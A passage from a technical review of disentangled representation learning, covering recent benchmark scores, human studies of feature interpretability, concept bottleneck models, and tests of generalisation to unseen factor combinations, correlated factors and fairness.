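- It can't find a single good network among bad ones, because nothing else resembles it.
- It doesn't penalise missing factors. A network that has learned only the sprite's position may outrank one that has learned all the factors less cleanly, so a user should also look at the number of informative features.
- It assumes that factors are continuous and that features rise or fall steadily with them, which excludes shape and full rotations.
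- It requires many training runs, which may be too expensive for a large network.

UDR's most important limit for interpretability is that it measures consistency, so a mixture that every seed produces gets a perfect score. In the three-pixel example, a linear VAE would find the same slight mixture of x and y every time. The faint patterns that Zietlow and colleagues added to their images probably had a similar effect, by making other axes preferable. Duan and colleagues explicitly restrict their argument to data without such manipulation. A high UDR is good evidence that a feature is reproducible, but someone still has to find out what the feature means.

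The method has since been used beyond VAEs. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses it to choose settings for an autoencoder trained on the internal activity of language models, and finds that UDR typically rises and falls with MCC. When even a hundred labels are available, training with them is usually better.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

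Recent methods score far higher than the VAEs of 2018. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a network to turn random noise into an image along a straight path. An encoder computes 20 features from the original image, and these steer the movement along the path. At every location, the network divides the movement among the features, and a penalty discourages overlap between their shares.

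The table compares this method with older VAEs and with two diffusion models, EncDiff (2024) and DyGA (2025). Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Each cell gives the FactorVAE score first and DCI disentanglement second. Cars3D contains computer-drawn cars, and MPI3D-toy contains simple renderings of a robot arm.

| Method | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D-toy |
|---|---|---|---|
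| FactorVAE | 0.91 / 0.16 | 0.84 / 0.61 | 0.15 / 0.24 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.86 / 0.14 | 0.87 / 0.61 | 0.18 / 0.24 |
| EncDiff | 0.77 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.87 / 0.69 |
| DyGA | 0.94 / 0.41 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.63 |
| Flow matching | 0.98 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.71 |

Training the flow-matching model requires a pretrained image encoder but no factor labels. Chi and colleagues report means and standard deviations but not the number of seeds. The model's advantage over the VAEs is far larger than the variation between runs, but its advantage over the best diffusion models often is not. On 3D Shapes, for example, DCI disentanglement is 0.977 ± 0.032 for flow matching and 0.969 ± 0.030 for EncDiff.

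The FactorVAE score no longer separates the leading methods on 3D Shapes, and on Cars3D it conflicts with DCI. On Cars3D, the FactorVAE model beats EncDiff on the FactorVAE score (0.91 to 0.77) but loses on DCI (0.16 to 0.28). The best model for Cars3D has a FactorVAE score of 0.98 but a DCI disentanglement below 0.5, which means many of its features still matter for more than one factor.

The number of features also affects the result. With 5 features for the seven factors of MPI3D-toy, the flow-matching model had a DCI disentanglement of 0.28, which rose to 0.65 with 10 features and 0.76 with 30. But completeness fell from 0.61 to 0.57 between 10 and 30 features, which suggests that the network was spreading factors over more features. Part of the rise in DCI disentanglement may also come from the inflation that Joshi and colleagues found in codes with many features per factor.

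For the CelebA photographs, Chi and colleagues use a score based on the gap between how well the best and second-best features recognise an attribute. Flow matching scored 0.913, DyGA 0.905 and FactorVAE 0.137. The progress therefore extends beyond artificial scenes, although this score, like MIG, doesn't measure whether a feature also responds to other attributes.

*Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad, 2026) describes a quite different design. Each feature in the autoencoder is a whole vector, chosen from a learned list. The network combines each vector with a fixed random vector that serves as that feature's label, then adds the results. Because the labels are nearly at right angles to one another, the network can recover each feature from the sum with only a little interference from the rest.

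Training uses no factor labels. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues gave every model the same encoder and decoder architecture and 1.5 times as many features as factors. They tuned one setting per model and data set on two seeds, then ran five seeds with the best value. The table shows average DCI disentanglement. VQ-VAE and QLAE are autoencoders that also restrict features to a limited set of values. Falcor3D and Isaac3D are sets of rendered indoor scenes, and the MPI3D images here are photographs of a real robot arm.

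| Method | 3D Shapes | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | MPI3D, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| QLAE | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Holographic | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

The holographic model has the highest average, 0.67, followed by VQ-VAE with 0.62. The ranking here also depends on the score used. On Falcor3D, the β-VAE had the lowest DCI disentanglement of the five models but the best result, 0.64, on a newer measure of whether each feature carries information about only one factor.

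Scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Chi and colleagues report a DCI disentanglement of 0.61 for the β-TCVAE on 3D Shapes, while Velasquez Olivera and colleagues report 0.40. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between recent methods.

Neither of the two 2026 methods gets its score from matching its features to a standard Gaussian. The flow-matching model uses N(0, I) only for the noise from which it builds an image, not to constrain its features. The holographic model controls the overall mean and variance of its vectors but restricts them to a discrete set. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues attribute its success to this restriction and to the near-independence of its labelled slots.

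## Testing whether people understand the features

Disentanglement scores compare features with generative factors, without involving people. When Ross, Chen and colleagues wrote *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), they knew of no work that had compared these scores with what people understand. They therefore devised a test in which participants get one slider for each feature of a model and use the sliders to turn one generated picture into another.

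### The slider task

For each question, the program picks the codes of two held-out images and decodes them into a starting picture and a target picture. Moving a slider changes one feature, and the decoder immediately redraws the starting picture. The screen also shows the percentage agreement between the two pictures. Participants solve the question by reaching 90% agreement, or 75% for handwritten digits, and may skip it after 30 seconds (45 for digits). Ross and colleagues expected that people who know what each slider does would set the sliders quickly, one after another, while people who don't would have to search.

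They used dSprites, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and a set of their own called Sinelines. Each example in Sinelines is a curve of 64 points that adds a straight line to a sine wave:

xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

The five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.

On dSprites and Sinelines, participants worked with three models, each with five features: a plain autoencoder, an ordinary VAE and a "ground-truth" model whose features are the true factors. For each data set, 15 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk answered five questions per model. The table gives averages and two disentanglement scores. Error is the squared difference from the target, summed over the time spent on a question, in thousands.

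| Model | DCI | MIG | Solved | Seconds per question | Difficulty (1–7) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 81 | 6.9 | 55.8 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 97 | 6.2 | 60.1 |
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 49 | 4.2 | 23.6 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 99 | 5.9 | 163.5 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 53 | 4.1 | 59.6 |
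| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 70 | 4.0 | 52.0 |

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they lowered the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.00011. People solved significantly more questions with the ground-truth model than with the autoencoder on both data sets (p = 0.0000006 on dSprites and 0.00002 on Sinelines). They also solved more with the VAE than with the autoencoder (p = 0.0009 and 0.002), and fewer with the VAE than with the ground truth (p = 0.003 and 0.006), but these differences were not significant. Error differed significantly across the three models, but the difference between the autoencoder and the ground truth narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.0003 and 0.0007). No difference in time was close to significant, and times are hard to interpret because people could give up on a question.

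### How well the scores predicted performance

Both disentanglement scores ranked the three models in the same order as the share of questions participants solved. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each data set had only three models, two of them chosen as extremes. Models with the same score can also differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. Both VAEs had a DCI disentanglement of 0.40, but participants found the one for dSprites almost as hard as the autoencoder and the one for Sinelines about as easy as the true factors.

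Ross and colleagues found a likely reason in a pilot study, in which three graduate students talked through what they were doing. In the Sinelines VAE, slope and height each had a slider, and only the wave's properties were mixed across sliders. In the dSprites VAE, two sliders moved the sprite diagonally, which confused the participant. As in Burgess and colleagues' blurred-dot example, training a VAE does little to favor horizontal and vertical axes over diagonal ones.

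People failed to solve a quarter of the dSprites questions even with the true factors, so a perfect disentanglement score doesn't mean that people find a model easy to control.

### Handwritten digits

MNIST has no known factors, so disentanglement scores are not available for it. Ross and colleagues compared five kinds of model on this dataset, with 15 new participants per model and seven questions each. The semi-supervised β-TCVAE received the digit labels during training and had a row of buttons for the digit as well as sliders. InfoGAN also had buttons but had to discover the digits without labels.

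| Model | Sliders | Solved | Difficulty (1–7) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 38% | 5.6 | 15.7 |
| VAE | 5 | 40% | 5.9 | 18.6 |
| InfoGAN | 5 in total, with buttons | 51% | 5.7 | 21.3 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 62% | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 5 and buttons | 73% | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 35% | 5.3 | 47.8 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 10 and buttons | 71% | 4.4 | 7.6 |

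With five sliders, the semi-supervised model had significantly lower error than the autoencoder (p < 0.0001). Its advantages in questions solved (p = 0.0006) and difficulty (p = 0.001) were not significant at the strict threshold.

The VAE and the β-TCVAE are the relevant models for Gaussian-aligned features learned without labels. The VAE did no better than the plain autoencoder. The β-TCVAE beat the autoencoder by a large margin, 24 points, but a t-test on the published averages and spreads gives p ≈ 0.015, which is only suggestive given the number of comparisons. Ross and colleagues conclude that methods that improve disentanglement on artificial data also improve interpretability on real data, but the evidence is much stronger for the model with labels than for the one without.

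The table probably understates the gap between the ten-slider models. Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who solved none of the seven questions, which left 88% of participants for the semi-supervised model but only 42% for the autoencoder. Counting the excluded people as zeros would lower the semi-supervised model's rate from 71% to about 62% and the autoencoder's from 35% to about 15%.

### The names people gave

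Ten computer science students also used the autoencoder, the β-TCVAE and the semi-supervised model, thinking aloud and labelling the sliders. Five students had models with five sliders, and the other five had models with ten.

In the five-slider autoencoder, four sliders got one name each, such as "stretch", and the fifth got none. In the semi-supervised model, participants agreed that the buttons set the digit and that one slider rotated or slanted it. They agreed much less on other sliders, one of which different people called "up", "Widthish" and "paint white". Participants often named the β-TCVAE's sliders after digits, such as "3-5-6" and "3-5-blob" for one slider and "6-7" for another. They could evidently see the same change, but it was from one digit to another and not in a property such as thickness.

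With five sliders, participants rated their understanding of the semi-supervised model at 3.6 out of 5 and of the autoencoder at 1.4. With ten sliders, the rating for the semi-supervised model fell to 2.4. Some of the extra sliders did almost nothing, and participants labelled them "nothing" or "ignore". In the ten-slider semi-supervised model, all five participants called one slider "thick" or "thickness", the clearest agreement on any slider.

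### A guessing task that failed

Ross and colleagues compared the slider task with a simpler one that resembles how researchers usually inspect features. Participants saw a picture and guessed whether one hidden feature was low, medium or high. To help them, the screen showed either latent traversals of that feature or examples with low, medium and high values. Sixty people did this task on dSprites and Sinelines.

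None of its measures distinguished the models significantly, and some differences were the opposite of what was expected. With sets of examples from Sinelines, participants were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. Some of the autoencoder's examples looked so alike that people could match pictures without working out what the feature did. The true factors included rotation and phase, whose lowest and highest values look the same because a full turn ends where it began. Accuracy on these was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

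The layout of the traversals also affected how well participants did. When traversals ran from left to right, participants struggled with the sprite's horizontal position but judged its vertical position almost perfectly.

People also did not notice when features were entangled. After seeing sets of examples, they rated whether a dSprites feature made sense, and the autoencoder's features averaged 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the true factors. Readers may likewise find a published traversal convincing even though the feature it shows is entangled.

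### What skill with sliders measures

The slider task avoids some of these problems, but people can solve it without understanding the features. When participants couldn't make sense of them, they moved one slider at a time until the agreement percentage stopped rising. One participant said this took so little thought that you could hold a conversation while doing it. Ross and colleagues argue that such searching doesn't explain their results. Participants did better with the semi-supervised model than with the β-TCVAE, even though it could reproduce a wider range of digits and so gave them more to search through. Performance also improved most consistently over successive questions for the ground-truth and semi-supervised models, as expected if people were learning what the sliders did.

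Performance also depends partly on the interface. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) gave 138 people a similar task with faces from an image generator, using between one and ten sliders. They left out the agreement percentage because some of the earlier participants had watched only that number. More sliders made the task harder. Preview images along each slider made people's actions more purposeful, but Dang and colleagues found no evidence that the previews improved speed or accuracy. A low completion rate can therefore reflect the number of sliders as well as the features behind them.

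The largest limitation is that the data (sprites, curves and digits) vary in few ways. The models had at most ten sliders, and Ross and colleagues suspect that people cannot understand a hundred features at once unless only a few matter at a time.

### Naming the features of faces

Face models have more features, and two later studies asked people to name them. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021), Higgins, Chang and colleagues trained β-VAEs on 2,100 photographs of faces. They showed 300 people traversals of 11 features, each applied to two faces, and asked them to choose the best description from 17 options, including "none of the above".

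On average, 32.1% of participants chose the most popular name for a feature, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% to 70.5%, and exceeded 30% for six of the 11 features. People therefore found some meaning in the features, but for a typical feature about two thirds of participants chose a name other than the most popular one. Some disagreed between similar concepts, such as eye size and eye distance. Participants also split between gender and hair length for the same feature, a difference that would matter to someone relying on the name.

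In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, Soulos and Isik (2024) had a higher success rate with a FactorVAE trained on CelebA. They named 16 of its 24 features and classed the other eight as entangled. But they were the only raters, and they had picked the model with the best Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking from several hundred. One of the named features covered both lighting and face width, and the "smile" feature sometimes added sunglasses.

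Other studies collect only opinions. *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, a 2026 paper on features of models that link images and text, reports three small studies with 21 to 23 people each, in which participants compared explanations, picked relevant concepts and rated descriptions. Such ratings can show which explanation people like, but the guessing task gives reason not to treat them as evidence of understanding.

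### Single neurons in monkeys

Higgins and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the β-VAE's features match single neurons. They used recordings from 159 neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain, made while two monkeys looked at the same 2,100 faces. For each neuron, they fitted a regression to predict its firing rate from a model's features. The alignment score is higher when the regression weight is concentrated on one feature rather than spread over many.

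The β-VAE scored higher than every alternative, including a plain autoencoder, an ordinary VAE, PCA, independent component analysis, two face classifiers and a hand-built model of faces. It scored about as high as random subsets of the neurons themselves. Across 400 β-VAEs, those ranked as more disentangled also aligned better with the neurons (r = 0.96).

The alignment score depends on individual features, so rotating the code would change it. The score can therefore show whether the model's axes are special. Higgins and colleagues also tested the neurons' axes by replacing the neurons with random mixtures of them, and alignment fell almost to the level of a random baseline. But this mixing was harsher than a rotation because all the weights were positive. Even if the original neurons had been independent, any two mixtures would have had a correlation of about 0.64, so some of the fall may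 come from the mixtures being so similar.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports a related result by Khosla and colleagues. They found that the axes of vision and hearing networks, and of sensory areas in the brain, match one another more closely than randomly rotated versions do. Together, these studies are evidence that some axes are natural, meaning that separate systems arrive at them.

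A feature could lie on a natural axis, and even match a neuron perfectly, without being something people can understand or name. The monkey study didn't involve naming, and people have no direct access to the axes of their own neurons. In the naming study, people agreed only modestly when naming features from the same kind of β-VAE that had matched the monkeys' neurons.

The match is also partial. A single β-VAE feature explained more than half as much variance as all 50 features of the hand-built model for only about 10% of the neurons. Soulos and Isik point out that only a handful of neurons aligned strongly with one feature. In their own brain scans of four people, several features predicted activity in each face region, although scans may be too coarse to reveal a one-to-one match. *Representation biases* (2025) warns that two systems can have closely matching representations even when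 their computations are only partly alike.

### Do readable concepts improve decisions?

Concept bottleneck models allow a more practical test because their concepts already have names. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 people in total. Participants judged whether emails were fraudulent in one study and which of two species a sparrow was in the other. The model used six concepts in each task, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", and was right on eight of the ten items each person saw. The table shows how often participants were right.

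| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

Concepts did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy over the label alone in either study. But when the model was wrong about an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). Neither overall trust in the model nor confidence differed significantly between the groups that had its help.

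About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, just significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). People who choose to use a tool may be more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the increase, since the same exclusion made no difference for emails. They suggest that concepts help most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to see.

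Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. They tested 12 people with expertise in dermatology, who diagnosed skin lesions, and 104 lay people, who played blackjack. In blackjack, seeing the concepts improved accuracy (p = 0.042), but changing them did not improve it significantly further. Players who changed concepts agreed with the model more often, sometimes when it was wrong.

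### Readable features in an unreadable model

People in these studies seem to have understood the concepts reasonably well. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right. But someone can know what a concept means without knowing how the model computes or uses it.

Furby and colleagues found that when people corrected a model's concepts, the list of concepts usually became more accurate, but the model's final answers mostly did not. In one group of dermatology participants, only 12 of 82 changes altered the diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the model weighs concepts differently from people. For example, if a model gave "scale" a weight of 0.1 and "plaque" a weight of 3, a doctor who regards scale as decisive could interpret both concepts correctly and still mispredict the model's answer.

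The slider task also leaves the encoder untested. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016) defines interpretability as being able to predict how a change in the data changes the representation, and how a change in the representation changes the data. The slider task tests only the second, since participants see the decoder turn features into pictures but never see the encoder assign a code to a new image. A size slider could work perfectly even if the encoder gave the wrong size for any sprite near a corner.

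In the sparrow study, people could catch the encoder's mistakes without understanding how it worked, because they could see whether the bird's chest was striped. Bogani and colleagues had selected photographs in which every concept was clearly visible. When users cannot check a concept themselves, a readable name does not let them detect the encoder's mistakes.

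## Testing the features on new data and later tasks

People who can't check a concept themselves can rely on its feature only if the feature keeps its meaning when the pictures change. Artificial images make this easy to test, because a researcher can leave some combinations of factors out of the training set and show them to the network later. A network that has learned both "square" and "on the right" should recognise a square on the right, even if every square in its training set was on the left.

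### Unseen combinations

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, ran this test on dSprites at three levels of difficulty.

- For the easiest test, they divided each of the five factors into three ranges, which gives 243 combinations, and left out one of them: small ovals at certain angles in the bottom right corner.
- For the next, they left out all squares in the right half of the picture, a sixth of the data. Other shapes still appeared there.
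- For the hardest, they left out everything in the right half, so the network never saw those positions at all.

They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs, and had each model reconstruct the missing images. Every model passed the easiest test and failed the other two, however disentangled its features were. When they failed, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while the more disentangled ones tended to draw a similar shape that they had seen at that position during training. The second error is harder to spot because the reconstruction looks plausible on its own.

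Training a network only to reconstruct pictures might not be enough to make it learn how factors combine. Montero and colleagues therefore added a task in which the network receives two pictures and the name of a factor, and has to redraw the first picture with that factor's value taken from the second. The table gives the reconstruction loss for the redrawn pictures.

| Left out of training | DCI disentanglement | Loss on training images | Loss on left-out images |
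|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all factors | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| A range of combinations | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| A range of values | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

Earlier studies had reported successes, such as a network that drew a room with white walls, a pink floor and a blue ceiling without having seen that combination. Montero and colleagues suspect that those studies left only a few combinations out of training, which a network can handle by blending similar pictures. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) also concludes that the early support for disentangled VAEs did not hold up in harder tests.

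### Separating the encoder from the decoder

A reconstruction may be wrong because the encoder gives the new picture the wrong code, or because the decoder draws the wrong picture from the right code. The 2021 paper tested the decoder alone by giving it the true factors, which are perfectly disentangled by definition. The decoder's loss was lower than that of the full models, but it still could not draw the missing squares.

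Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) then examined the encoder in *Lost in Latent Space*. They used the two-picture task again because it produces very clean features. In one version, the network makes the new code by copying a single feature from the second picture's code into the first's. When trained without squares on the right, this VAE reached a disentanglement score of almost exactly 1, but its loss rose from 7.5 on the training images to 367 on the squares left out of training.

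The codes of the training images formed a regular grid, with shape along one axis and position along the other. The encoder moved the unseen squares towards the codes of other shapes, when they should have filled the gap in the grid. Their codes usually preserved position but not shape, so the value of the shape feature depended on where the sprite was. This is concept leakage, and a test on the training images would not detect it.

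Because the encoder and decoder had trained together, the decoder could still have caused the failure. To rule this out, Montero and colleagues trained encoders alone, using labels, to predict the true factors. They also trained a decoder on the complete data set, froze it, and trained a new encoder with it on data that excluded the right-hand squares. Both kinds of encoder misplaced the unseen squares. Each half of the network therefore fails even when the other half is as good as it can be. The encoder's failure matters more to someone inspecting the features, because the encoder produces the values they read.

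### Which combinations fail

The networks failed on only some of the new combinations. The table gives results from the 2022 paper for models with disentanglement scores of at least 0.96. Losses are comparable only within a data set, because the MPI3D models used a different loss.

| Data set | Left out of training | Loss on training images | Loss on left-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Squares on the right | 7.5 | 367 |
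| 3D Shapes | Pill shapes in blue and purple | 3,459 | 5,051 |
| 3D Shapes | Some pairs of floor and wall colour | 3,467 | 3,499 |
| MPI3D | Cylinders in half of the arm's positions | 1.59 | 5.23 |
| MPI3D | Cylinders and spheres on a salmon background | 1.69 | 2.52 |

Montero and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the two factors affect the same pixels. Floor colour and wall colour affect separate parts of the picture, so a network can learn each one independently. Shape and position jointly determine whether a pixel is white, so the network has to learn how they interact. The contrast is clear on 3D Shapes, where the loss rose by about 1,590 for the hard combination and 32 for the easy one. It is weaker on MPI3D, where even the easy combination raised the loss by half.

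The loss also depends on how much of the area around the gap was in the training data. When a data set contained only circles and the gap was in the middle of the picture, the loss rose from 116 to 158. With the gap in a corner, it rose from 114 to 4,313. A gap in the middle has positions from the training data on every side, so the network can interpolate. Adding a second shape made even the middle gap difficult.

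Montero and colleagues also tried a model with discrete features for shape and another designed to capture dependencies between factors. Neither passed the hard tests. The 2022 paper *Right for the Right Latent Factors* describes the same kind of error on 3D Shapes. When given an object with an unseen combination of colour and shape, its baseline models usually got the colour right but often drew the shape paired with that colour in training.

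### Values outside the training range

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, asked whether these failures occur only in VAEs. They trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches, including the β-VAE, three methods that learn from related pairs of images, ordinary networks trained with labels, and large networks pretrained on other photographs. Each model had to predict the factors behind an image. For the disentanglement methods, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a small network to read the factors from its features.

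One test withheld all values of a factor above some threshold from training. For example, a model would train on small and medium objects and then be tested on large ones. Accuracy fell for every approach, most of all on MPI3D's photographs, the most realistic images in the study. On artificial portraits that varied in properties such as age, smile and hair colour, unseen combinations of these properties caused only a slight drop, but values outside the training range still caused problems.

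When only one factor was outside its range, the models predicted the others almost as well as before, although less consistently. Their errors on the unfamiliar factor followed a pattern, which Schott and colleagues measured with the ratio

r = |prediction − training mean| / |true value − training mean|

Suppose the sizes in training average 0.3 and a new object has size 0.9. If the model predicts 0.5, then r = (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 0.33. For the models trained with labels, r was mostly between 0 and 1, so their predictions for extreme values were too close to the training average. A person reading such a size feature would see an ordinary value for an object larger than any in the training set.

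Comparing networks would not reveal the error either. On dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D, the models' predictions for unfamiliar values correlated with one another at 0.57 or higher, across architectures and random seeds. Agreement between seeds, which Duan and colleagues use to find disentangled models, therefore doesn't show that a feature's value is correct outside the training range.

Among the disentanglement methods, models with higher DCI disentanglement tended to predict the factors better (a correlation of 0.63), though this varied with the data set and the test. But these methods as a group did worse than networks trained directly with labels. Schott and colleagues also ran a control in which the code separated the factors perfectly on the test images too, and the small network then recovered them with an R² of at least 0.99. Features that kept their meaning on new data would thus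 solve the problem, but none of the training methods produced them. The identifiability proofs don't guarantee such features, since they cover only the distribution of the training data.

### Factors that go together in training

The tests so far removed some combinations of properties completely, but in ordinary data some combinations are only rare. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of height and foot length, which are different properties but strongly correlated.

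As with hair length and gender, two faithful features would be correlated too, so they would not match N(0, I). If height *h* and foot length *f* each follow N(0, 1) and have a correlation of 0.9, these two mixtures do match it:

- feature 1 = 0.51(*h* + *f*)
- feature 2 = 2.24(*h* − *f*)

The first feature is overall body size, and the second is height relative to foot length. Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that if a model assumes independent features but the true factors are dependent, it can match the data perfectly only with an entangled code. By the impossibility theorem, entangled codes can fit as well as the disentangled one, but here they fit better.

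To see what happens in practice, Träuble and colleagues sampled training images so that two factors, c₁ and c₂, tended to rise together:

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

The constant α puts both factors on the same scale, and σ sets how far a pair of values can fall from the line. They set σ to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 of the factor's full range, which gives correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. All other factors stayed independent. They trained 180 models per setting, using the six VAE methods from the study of 12,000 models.

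The table shows how hard it was to separate the two correlated factors in the learned features. Higher scores mean more entanglement. The median for the other pairs of factors is in brackets.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes, object size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites, rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
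| MPI3D, two movements of the arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

The effect was large on 3D Shapes and much smaller on the other two data sets, where these pairs were already hard to separate. With the strongest correlation on 3D Shapes, even the most disentangled model had learned the equivalent of the body-size features. One feature changed size and viewing angle together along the line of the correlation, and another changed them at right angles to that line. Ordinary disentanglement scores, which cover all factors at once, were not enough to reveal the problem.

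The same model also reconstructed objects with combinations of size and viewing angle that almost never occurred in training. Lines of equal size and equal angle ran diagonally through its code space, and the codes for the new images continued these lines beyond the training data. This seems to conflict with the failures that Montero and colleagues found, but the difference may arise because size and angle vary smoothly, while most of those failures involved shape. The result also comes from a model that Träuble and colleagues chose for its high score.

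### Repairing correlated features

If the factors lie along straight lines in the code, a few labels should be enough to realign the axes with them. Träuble and colleagues used labels to find the two features that mattered most for the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from these features to the factors, and replaced the features with the regression's predictions. For the strongest correlation on 3D Shapes, 100 labels lowered the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, but 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15, about twice the level of the other pairs. For the medium correlation, 100 labels lowered it from 0.26 to 0.10, which is close to normal.

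This repair fails when the mixture involves more than two features. Linear regression also struggles with factors that have no natural order, such as colour, though a nonlinear function can help. And someone has to know which factors are correlated before labelling them.

Training on pairs of images that differ in one factor worked better, often giving a perfect DCI disentanglement score however strong the correlation was. The pairs followed the same correlation, so the two images usually differed only slightly in a correlated factor, but even a small change in size alone shows that size and angle are separate. Such pairs can be hard to get for images of people because, as Träuble and colleagues acknowledge, it may be impossible to change a property such as sex or race and keep everything else the same.

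In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) avoid using labels by dropping the assumption that factors are independent. They assume only that every combination of two factors' values is possible, however rare. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can stand on sand. Simon and colleagues make a similar assumption in their identifiability proof.

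The training penalty is computed on the codes of a batch of images, two features at a time. It takes every combination of the values that the two features have in the batch, whether or not an image has that combination, and returns the largest distance from any of them to the nearest actual code. Suppose a batch contains all four combinations of animal and background, and a disentangled code gives them the values (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Every combination of feature values occurs, so the penalty is 0. Rotating the code by 45° turns the square formed by these four points into a diamond. The values now include 0 for the first feature and 0.71 for the second, but no image has both, and the nearest code is 0.71 away, so the penalty is 0.71.

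The penalty ignores how often a combination occurs, so fifty cows on grass and one on sand would give the same result as equal numbers of each. But a batch with no cow on sand would give the disentangled code a penalty of 1. The method therefore tolerates strong correlations only if the rare combinations appear in the batch.

In its basic form, this method replaces the KL term, so nothing pulls the features towards a standard Gaussian. It can also be added to a β-VAE. The largest gains Roth and colleagues report, across more than 20,000 models on three benchmarks, are 61% in DCI disentanglement and 28% in classification when the correlations changed between training and testing. The penalty does not select the axes entirely by itself, so Roth and colleagues still rely on the autoencoder biases that Rolínek and colleagues described.

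### Fewer labels for later tasks

Features that keep their meaning only on familiar data could still be useful if they made later tasks easier to learn. Researchers had often assumed that a classifier would need fewer labelled examples if each property had its own feature. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the factors from the features of their 12,000 models, and compared accuracy with 100 labelled samples to accuracy with 10,000. If disentanglement reduced the need for labels, classifiers using disentangled features should have lost less accuracy when they had only 100.

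They found no reliable gain. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They concluded, a little more cautiously, that more disentanglement does not necessarily reduce the number of labels needed.

The task may have been too simple for separate features to help, since even a linear classifier can recover a factor from a rotated code.

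*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2019) found a benefit on a harder task. Its puzzles resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which a person works out the rule behind rows of pictures and chooses the missing one. A network has to discover which properties the rule concerns, compare them across several pictures and ignore the other properties. Networks that received more disentangled features learned to do this from fewer examples. This result is compatible with the other study, where the task was to identify a single factor from a single picture rather than a relation between many pictures. Montero and colleagues point out that the benefit is mainly that networks need fewer examples, which is different from handling unseen combinations of factors.

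### Fairness

*On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019), also by Locatello and colleagues, measured the fairness of predictions rather than their accuracy. Suppose a classifier should predict one property of a person without letting another, such as gender, influence the result. If a feature mixes the two, the prediction will shift with gender even when the properties are unrelated in the population. With a separate feature for each property, the classifier can ignore gender. Locatello and colleagues found that models with higher disentanglement scores tended to give fairer predictions.

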